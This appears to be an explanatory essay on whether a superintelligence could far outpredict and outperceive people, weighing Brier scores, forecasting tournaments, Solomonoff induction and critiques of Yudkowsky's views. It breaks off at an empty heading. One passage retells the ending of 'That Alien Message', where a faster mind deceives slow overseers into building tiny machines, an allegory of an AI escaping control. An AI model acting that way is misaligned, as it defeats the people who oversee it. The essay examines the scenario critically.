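# Whether superintelligent AI would far exceed human prediction and perception

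## What the claim says and how it can be measured

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Superintelligent*, last revised in 2016, traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The long dispute about whether advanced AI could endanger humanity is partly about foresight. Some writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, hold that a superintelligence would foresee events and read physical signals far better than any person or institution. Others reply that nobody can know much of the future, that the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted, or that more computation does not amount to perception or understanding.

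The two sides often talk past each other. "Far better" means little until one says better than whom, and with what information.

### Four claims of different strength

A superintelligence might predict somewhat better than the best people, far better than them, or as well as physics allows, or it might be omniscient. An argument against omniscience does not refute the three weaker claims, and evidence that machines will predict slightly better than people is not yet evidence that they will predict far better.

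The classic picture of omniscience comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every body. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no physical system could be such an intellect, however much computing power it had, because every measurement has finite precision and tiny errors soon grow large in chaotic systems.

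Yudkowsky also calls superintelligences "bounded", but notes that a supernova's heat is bounded too. He claims that a superintelligence would be "epistemically efficient" relative to every human and every human group, meaning that none of them could predict its errors in advance. It might not estimate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no person could know beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too low. If a person could foresee that error, the system could too, and it would already have corrected for it.

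Efficiency of this kind means that a guess is the best available, but the guess can still be far off. Performing as well as possible also does not imply a large lead over people. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon, and even the cleverest machine could then only draw against them. A machine's possible lead depends on the headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because people already do the task almost perfectly or because the task is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

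A system can also beat everyone without being efficient. The LessWrong wiki entry *relative ability* describes a machine whose play shocks human masters but that still occasionally makes a move a master can see is wrong. According to the entry, computers always won at chess by 2006, but human advice could still improve their play until around 2016.

### Prediction, perception and steering

Prediction here means assigning probabilities to things one has not yet observed. These may be future events, like the result of an election, or existing facts that nobody has checked, like whether a lump is malignant. Perception means getting usable information about the world from physical signals such as light, sound or vibration. Philosophers dispute whether it also requires conscious experience, but the measurements below don't depend on the answer.

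In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means acting to bring about a chosen outcome. They separate the two because very good predictors who start from the same information will tend to agree, since there is only one reality to check predictions against. Very good generals on opposite sides of a war, however, will not steer towards the same result.

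Steering and foresight can also exist separately. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather, because it corrects the temperature as it changes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the same website, that a person playing the chess program Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can easily predict who will win.

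*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the magazine Reason, objects that the definition merges understanding with acting and so builds the conclusion into the premise. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without being able to clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very good prediction requires steering anyway, since someone has to design the experiments and decide what to think about next. This dispute is about whether a strong predictor would also be an agent with aims of its own. How accurate its predictions could be is a separate question, and people know how to measure predictive accuracy.

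### The Brier score

If a forecaster says 60% and the event happens, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. Judging such forecasts takes a series of them and a rule for scoring them. The rule most forecasting contests use goes back to Glenn Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. He complained that weather forecasters could "play the system" by announcing whatever their office's scoring method favoured. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that forecasters can expect to do best on by stating the probability they believe.

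In its modern form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Brier's original version also added the squared difference for the opposite outcome, so on yes-or-no questions its scores are exactly twice the modern ones and range from 0 to 2. Some of the forecasting literature still uses the original version, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. All figures below use the modern scale.

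Now suppose that, given everything anyone has observed, an event has chance *p*, and a forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) stays the same whatever the forecaster says. The quantity (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating the wrong number. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster does best by answering honestly.

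Put in a chance of 60%. The best possible forecaster says 60% and expects 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% gets 0.25. All the knowledge and reasoning in the world, applied to this question, buys an improvement of 0.01. (Someone who reasons that the event is likely and therefore says 100% expects 0.40, much worse than the ignoramus.)

A lead this small is hard to detect. The perfect forecaster would have to answer roughly 400 independent questions like this one before its lead over a coin-flip was two standard errors above zero. The possible lead is much larger on questions where the evidence supports 95%, because the best expected score is about 0.05 and the coin-flip still gets 0.25. Two forecasters with similar scores may therefore be equally good, or the questions may have left the better one almost no room to do better.

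A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked this for 85 forecasts of rain and found that when the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, a person who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts got a better score, about 0.10, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

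Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a logarithmic score, partly because it gives the same total whether one treats "blue and dry" as one question or two. A forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen loses one point under Brier's rule but infinitely many under the logarithmic rule, so the choice could matter for rare disasters. For ordinary questions, the example supports the same conclusion under both rules.

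### How a new measurement moves the limit

The limit of 0.24 held "given everything anyone has observed". Change what people observe and the limit changes.

Suppose we want to predict whether a water pump will fail within a year, and we know only its age and make. Sixty per cent of such pumps fail. Vibration sensors then show that half the pumps vibrate heavily and have a 90% chance of failing, while the other half vibrate little and have a 30% chance. The average chance is still 60%, but the best expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first group, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, and 0.15 overall.

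The sensor improves the expected score by 0.09, nine times as much as perfect reasoning could improve on a coin-flip forecast without it. Even an engineer who reads the sensor crudely, forecasting 80% for the shaky pumps and 40% for the quiet ones, has an expected score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.24 of a perfect predictor without the sensor.

Statisticians call the error that remains even with the best possible prediction irreducible, or aleatoric, and the error that comes from ignorance reducible, or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put the odds at 50% in both cases, but a dictionary can only answer the question about the word. They also show that two groups that overlap on one feature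 can separate cleanly when a second is added, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. They conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute.

An extra measurement lowers the irreducible part on average, but it can make a particular case less certain. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of a property whose listed features make a sale look almost impossible. Learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the chance of a sale closer to even. Extra features also make the learning problem harder, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, because a learner needs more data to work out what they all mean. Many new sensor readings would therefore lower the limit but make it harder to reach, and superior reasoning might help considerably with that difficulty.

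Predicting how people's lives turn out is one test of how much this matters in practice. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) revisits a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict teenagers' school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey responses gathered between birth and age nine. The best entry scored 0.19, where 0 means guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. During the term in question, he attended his online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

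No algorithm could have found the basement in data that stopped at age nine. Lundberg and colleagues call this kind of error irreducible because only changing the task, by choosing a different outcome or different features, can lower it. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) accept the arithmetic but object to the term "irreducible". They argue that an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of information may be easy to predict from another, and that nobody can say how close present methods are to the limit of prediction because nobody knows what data people will one day be able to collect. They accept that some outcomes may always be random. Their warning seems right, but if the limit is unknown, it may also be close.

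More data of the same kind may not improve a forecast at all. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a toy case. A hidden coin determines what happens in one region, but every record comes from another region, where outcomes don't depend on the coin. The forecast for the first region stays at 50% even after a billion such records, but a single observation from that region would remove the uncertainty.

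A superintelligence that only thought harder about existing records would be limited by the same evidence as anyone else who had them, but one that built a new instrument or ran an experiment could gather more. Prediction and perception therefore belong to one question. "Near the limit" can mean near the limit of the present evidence or of any evidence that physics would let someone gather, and a demonstration that people are near the first limit doesn't establish that they are near the second.

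### Better than whom?

The human side of the comparison needs the same care. It might be one person, a trained team, or a team with software.

The best evidence on this comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to forecast hundreds of geopolitical and economic events, and the organisers ranked them by Brier score. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, a group of thousands of online volunteers led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them into teams together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters' performance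 held up two years in a row, although one would expect many of them to have been lucky at first and to do worse the next year.

A superforecaster is a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The name can misleadingly suggest a distinct group. The essay *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* points out that 2% of any group are in its top 2%, and that nothing in Tetlock's work shows a natural break between superforecasters and everyone else.

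*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, credits the victory to five things: finding talented people, training them in probability, putting them in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. Because of those algorithms, the human record was already partly the work of software.

Prediction markets are another way to pool judgement. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading, and the trade moves the price. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the stock market as a better predictor than any individual across a great many companies at once. They infer from the lack of people who reliably beat it that hardly anyone can predict much better than the market.

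Beating one gifted forecaster is therefore a fairly modest feat, much smaller than beating the elite teams, the markets and people with good software, all of them working from the same information. Yudkowsky is committed to the larger feat because his claim covers every human and human group. Cost complicates the comparison further. The essay *superhuman isn't well specified* describes how OpenAI's o3 model outscored the average paid online worker on a set of visual puzzles by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost far more than the workers charged. Contests between AI systems and superforecasters are now under way, and a later section gives the results.

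### The main positions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to predict far better than any person or human institution, though not to know everything. Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve on people substantially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) puts the gain much lower, because exponential growth in knowledge may extend foresight only linearly and leave machines marginally ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave ample room to improve on people, but argue that some important ones leave little, perhaps including the prediction of some human behaviour. Others think the best forecasters and markets already extract most of the predictive information in the available evidence. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can know how accurate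 predictions could become. Some philosophers doubt that more computing power would produce perception or understanding at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea of a scale that runs from narrow AI through general intelligence to superintelligence.

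## The case that a superintelligence would predict far better than people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem "where there is room to substantially improve over human performance". A machine that predicted only slightly better than people on those problems wouldn't count as superintelligent, but the definition doesn't settle which problems have that room.

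A footnote gives noughts and crosses as the example and adds that the limit "only applies to very tiny games". But headroom is also small where a task is too hard for anyone, as Heninger and Johnson point out, and the footnote doesn't cover such cases. For example, physicists can't say when a particular radioactive atom will decay, only how likely it is to decay within the hour, and if quantum theory is right, no mind could do better.

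Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry requires a superintelligence to be "strongly superhuman", meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or else at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. A machine could therefore meet this definition and still have hardly any lead over people on questions like the earlier 60% example, where even a perfect forecast barely beats a coin flip. Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that most important questions leave plenty of room to predict better than people do, and their reason is mainly the differences between brains and computers.

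### Brains, machines and the room above people

Human brains are unlikely to be the best possible predictors. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners leave descendants, and those brains had to fit through a mother's pelvis and run on the food available. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that people are unlikely to be near the upper bound of general intelligence because biology limits the size, speed and architecture of brains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a technological civilisation, because our ancestors began building one roughly as soon as they were clever enough. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay from 2011, calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the physical limit.

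Yudkowsky also thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises his view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, both in neuron count and in performance on various tasks. If he is right, superforecasters' lead over other people is weak evidence of how much better a machine could predict.

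These arguments make it very unlikely that people are the best possible thinkers. They don't show how much a better thinker could improve a given forecast, and for some events, such as the toss of a fair coin, greater intelligence gives no advantage.

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which would help a forecaster in different ways. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares roughly estimate that a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain does, even if imitating one firing of a neuron took 1,000 transistor operations. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even an unusually fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. The estimate assumes that someone knows how to imitate the neurons and has enough hardware to run them all at once. At that speed, a forecaster could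 put a year's research into a question in under an hour, which would help a lot when time is short but wouldn't make up for a lack of evidence.

A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing system. Part of the benefit comes from averaging. Suppose that each forecaster's stated chance typically misses the true chance by 0.2, which costs 0.04 on the Brier score. If *n* forecasters have errors with no common bias, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the average forecast costs

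0.04 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging 100 forecasts reduces the expected squared error to 0.0004 if the forecasters' errors are independent, but only to about 0.02 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and adding a million more forecasters would barely change the second figure. Averaging forecasts from identical copies of one AI that all make the same mistake doesn't improve accuracy. The copies could still divide up the reading, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* notes that AI systems can exchange information at much higher bandwidth than people and might come to outnumber the billions of human workers.

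A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chess, where one human player can defeat any number of trained monkeys working together. They also list known flaws in human thinking that a machine might not share, such as looking for arguments only against conclusions one dislikes. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, looks for room for improvement in two abilities that experts rely on, pattern recognition and mental simulation. For forecasting, quality is probably the most important of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, because a better mind might think of an explanation that no person would have considered in any amount of time.

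An AI with a broad enough range of skills might outperform any one person. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that a single system that combined all the separate skills machines had in 2020, from translation to winning games, would on average outperform any individual across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". Yudkowsky's claim also covers humanity as a whole, and average performance across all possible problems is a poor guide to performance on the problems forecasters care about.

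The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues instead from past automation. It says that once people find a way to automate a mental task, computers usually do it far better than people, and that in board games and protein structure prediction they spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing it. Proteins are the better example here because a protein's shape is a hidden fact, and working it out is prediction in the sense used above. The evidence was also already public when Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold inferred more from it than any biologist had.

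But AlphaFold had well over 100,000 solved structures to learn from, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. A chess program can play millions of games against itself. Someone forecasting a coup or an election has far fewer past cases, and conditions may have changed since they occurred. The record shows that existing data can hold much more than experts have found in them, but not that every kind of data does.

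Yudkowsky and Soares expect ordinary training to produce much of the improvement in prediction. Developers score an AI's predictions against what happened and adjust the system to score better. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that more computing power and data may therefore remove a prediction error without anyone having to find its cause. That seems right, but the scores come from recorded outcomes, so a system can learn from them only what the records contain.

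### *That Alien Message*

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky tries to show that a better mind could learn vastly more from the same evidence.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, about one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes look synchronised only from Earth. Scientists record them as a string of ones and zeros.

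They find patterns almost at once. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group resembles its neighbour. After 16,384 bits, the sequence begins to roughly repeat, which suggests the rows of a picture. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, having transmitted a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows.

After years of work, the scientists are left with two theories. The grid may be a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it may encode a cellular automaton, a simple computer world in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show brilliant students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

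A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like the automaton theories' predictions. Physicists work out laws of motion for the objects. The third grid, ten years later, contains the first information about acceleration, so the physicists have to make a major correction. The fourth adds little, and the fifth through seventh look as expected.

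The people in the story thus work out much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of video. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using what he saw efficiently. In the story's best-known claim, he says that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

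Yudkowsky's wording is more careful than many retellings. He writes that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps behind Newtonian mechanics, but doesn't claim that three frames would establish it. The third frame presumably matters for the same reason as the third grid. Two frames of a moving object give a speed, and a third gives the first estimate of acceleration.

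He also accepts that evidence has limits. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version. And a bit provides no information about a quantity if the two aren't correlated in any world that might be real. He argues that these limits are far above anything people achieve, including the scientists in the story.

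Later in the story, the people of Earth turn out to stand for the AI. The senders are slow and rather dim aliens who are trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity studies the aliens' psychology, gets onto their internet and tricks one of them into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines. All of this takes three days of the aliens' time, which is half a billion years for humanity.

That is a speed advantage of about 60 billion, six million times the 10,000-fold advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in their book. A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours could do about 82 years of thinking in three days. The decade of study per frame is less of a problem, because such a mind could pause the video and do ten years of thinking in under nine hours, although in the story a whole civilisation works on each frame.

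A larger weakness is that the five-dimensional theory succeeds because Yudkowsky wrote the story that way. In another story, a thousand theories could have fitted the same grid equally well. Whether a few frames are enough to identify the physics behind them depends on how many simple theories fit, and there is a branch of mathematics about that.

### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky measures his fictional scientists against Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The method starts with every computer program that outputs a string of ones and zeros. Each program has a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. As observations come in, the method eliminates each program whose output disagrees with them. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the total weight of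 the surviving programs that output a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the survivors.

A 10-bit program starts with about a million times the weight of a 30-bit program, so the method strongly favours simple explanations, but it drops them as soon as they fail. When the environment involves chance, the programs assign probabilities to outcomes, and those that gave higher probabilities to what actually happened gain weight relative to the rest.

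In 1978, Solomonoff proved a limit on how wrong this method can be. Let *p* be the true chance that the next bit is a 1, given everything before it, and let *q* be the chance that the method states. If a program of *K* bits can compute the true chances, then

expected total of (*q* − *p*)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K* ≈ 0.347 × *K*,

however long the sequence runs. If the shortest program that describes the environment has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347.

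The proof starts with the fact that the method gives the true description a weight of at least 2 to the power of minus *K*. The probability it assigns to any sequence is therefore at least that fraction of the true probability. This means its total logarithmic loss can exceed that of the true probabilities by at most *K* bits, or *K* × ln 2 in natural units. For any yes-or-no prediction, the squared gap between the method's probability and the true one is at most half the expected extra logarithmic loss, which gives the bound.

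The theorem limits only the avoidable part of the Brier score, so even the ideal learner can't predict fair coin tosses. A version of the same argument applies to any rival forecaster that a computer could imitate. Given the same observations, the rival's logarithmic score can never beat the method's by more than the length of the program that imitates the rival. This is nearly a formal version of Yudkowsky's claim about efficiency, although a program that imitated a human forecaster might be extremely long.

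This result encourages people who think a superintelligence could learn a lot from very little data, because the total error is finite even if the sequence never ends. Over a million bits, the average penalty in the 1,000-bit example is at most 0.00035. An uncompressed colour image with a million pixels has 24 million bits. If 1,000 bits described everything in front of the camera, the ideal learner would have learned to predict it well long before the end of the first frame.

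But the program has to describe everything the camera records. The laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, while the lens, the light and the position of every blade of grass would take more. The bound is also no use at first, because always predicting 50% gives a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, and the bound guarantees nothing better until about 1.4 × *K* bits have arrived. That is nearly six frames if the scene takes 100 million bits to describe. The theorem also covers only prediction of the next observation. Two theories that make the same predictions keep the same relative weights forever, so the method can predict perfectly without ever identifying which is correct.

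No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without producing their next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which programs will never stop. A machine could skip the long and slow programs, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of exactly 1,000 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solomonoff's theorem shows that a learner with unlimited computing power quickly learns to predict a simple environment, but a physical learner has to take shortcuts, and the theorem doesn't establish how well any shortcut works. A machine that could be built might come much closer to this ideal than people do, or only a little closer. Present language models don't settle which, because they learn from trillions of words, far more than any person could read.

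Yudkowsky calls Solomonoff induction a formalism, and he uses this ideal only to show that the upper limit on prediction is very high. He writes that he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no Bayesian superintelligence (one that updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives) will come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently.

### What three frames of an apple contain

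*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, discusses Yudkowsky's apple example. The physicist takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list after seeing three frames and nothing else, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. This is a stronger claim than the one in the story. Although titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the machine would write down the equations, titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too, and that knowledge counts only if one can use it.

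titotal agrees that the first few images would teach the machine a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near its centre move further than those at its edges, and some markings vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that movement can speed up. But the returns soon diminish, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple contains almost nothing that the first 2,000 didn't. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is no better than a toy one.

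Under Newton's law, all masses also attract each other, but in a video of falling apples, two apples fall side by side without appearing to move towards each other. titotal considers two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. The attraction between them is less than three trillionths of a newton, and in ten seconds it would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's own figure is roughly ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between masses in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built experiment with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

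Simpler theories than Newton's also explain the video. Everything might just accelerate downwards, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object, the Earth, about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The video gives even less reason to choose general relativity. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory included a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and an even smaller bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

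The spaceship example is less damaging than it looks. Einstein got to general relativity by noticing that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that saw several objects fall at the same rate and thought of the spaceship would have found his starting point. The inverse-square form of Newton's law isn't arbitrary either, because an influence that spreads out evenly in three dimensions weakens with the square of the distance. A real video also records shadows and reflections, which are evidence about light, and the theory of light is another route to relativity. However, an ordinary webcam would lose most of the fine detail a physicist would want.

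These replies help explain how a superintelligence might come up with general relativity, but they don't give it a reason to believe the theory. For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by something like a billionth of a metre, while a webcam might resolve a millimetre. The frames would look the same under either theory, so by Yudkowsky's own rule about uncorrelated bits, they can't favour either one. The machine's ranking would depend entirely on which theory it found simpler to begin with.

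So the story's literal claim may well be true, but it is about what a superintelligence could imagine. Having general relativity on its list of theories would not help it predict the fourth frame. The benefit would come later, when it had to decide what to measure next. A mind that already had both theories would know to check the orbit of Mercury, while human astronomers stumbled on the anomaly and then went more than half a century without a good explanation. titotal similarly grants that an AI with the same information as human scientists could have worked out the laws of physics much faster.

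A real superintelligence would start with human physics and many textbooks, rather than just an apple. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that it might refine that physics but very likely wouldn't overturn known laws. If so, most of its advantage in everyday prediction would have to come from applying familiar laws to complicated situations, which is a different skill from the one in Yudkowsky's story.

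### Can a mind improve its predictions from the inside?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself and soon leaves people far behind. Bostrom describes the speed of the process with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is. If the system does the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the greater difficulty cancels out the greater effort, and intelligence grows only linearly.

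Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) applies the formula to prediction, because an agent needs to predict well to achieve almost anything else. If prediction is hard enough to improve, he argues, there will be no intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom fears. Benthall models a predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the data, then rescales the probabilities so that they total one. An agent that rewrites its own code might make this calculation more accurate. But once the calculation is exact, the agent's performance depends on the data, and editing its own code doesn't give it more data or better data.

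This seems sound as an argument against unlimited improvement through self-modification alone, but weaker as an argument that people are safe from being outclassed. A perfect update is an upper limit, and Benthall's model doesn't show how far below it people are. Exact Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses requires far too much computation for a brain or any present computer, so both rely on approximations. A machine that rewrote itself to approximate the calculation much better could improve a great deal before it reached the limit.

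The model also takes the set of hypotheses as given, which may be its most important omission. Einstein had little data that other physicists lacked. They all knew that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, and astronomers had reported the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, twenty years before he was born, but nobody before him had thought of general relativity. If many problems are like this, a mind that is better at inventing hypotheses could predict much better without any new observations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such gains would be large for political and economic events, for reasons discussed later.

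An agent can also gather new data. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that good prediction requires experiments, and Benthall's argument does not rule out an AI running them. But he is right that the speed of data collection would then limit the AI's progress. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person can design a five-year drug trial in minutes but must still wait five years for the result, unless it finds a quicker measurement that answers the same question. New sensors might sometimes provide one.

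## The case that a superintelligence would perceive far more than people

Human senses detect only a small part of what can be measured. Human eyes respond to light with wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, while instruments detect everything from radio waves kilometres long to gamma rays shorter than the width of an atom, including X-rays, which people cannot feel. The eye also reduces every mixture of wavelengths to the responses of three kinds of cone cell, so two lights with different spectra can look identical. A young adult hears from about 20 to 20,000 hertz, which excludes most bat calls and the deep rumble of a distant volcano.

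### Ten bits a second

Most of what the senses do take in has no effect on what a person does next. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist processes 10 bits a second. Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason the rate is so low. In blindfold speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to learn which of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements he was looking at, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled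 pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Reading is faster, at up to 45 bits a second.

A cone cell can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister conclude that people use about one bit in every hundred million.

That ratio is probably too large, because the typist's 10 bits are what remains after removing everything predictable, while the eye's 1.6 billion bits are a capacity, and neighbouring cones mostly carry the same information. A compressed high-definition film takes about 5 million bits a second, according to The New York Times (2024), and by that figure people use about one bit in 500,000.

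Other critics think 10 bits a second is too low. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the newspaper that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep a person upright, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and change 10 times a second. The true figure must be lower, because this calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, just as counting the keys on the typist's keyboard ignores the predictability of English. Even 465 bits a second is less than a ten-thousandth of the compressed film's rate.

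In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) points out that the measurements count only choices that change the outcome of a task. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes a few such choices a second, but their fingers also make many fine corrections that the measurements leave out. There may also be a faster stream of inner plans that never reaches behaviour, though Jiang treats its size as an open question.

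The discarded bits may not be worth having, since most of them describe things like the exact brightness of a wall. Better evidence of a real loss is that people can attend to only one thing at a time. Guests at a party can pick one conversation out of the noise, but they can't follow all the others at the same time, even though every voice reaches their ears. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel. A machine with enough hardware could follow every conversation at the party and notice when two of them contradicted each other.

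Zheng and Meister expect that connecting human brains to computers would not let people catch up with a superintelligence, because the brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone can already carry. Jiang, however, expects implants to bring real gains at first, then smaller ones as how fast people form intentions becomes the bottleneck.

### Where the senses are already close to the limit

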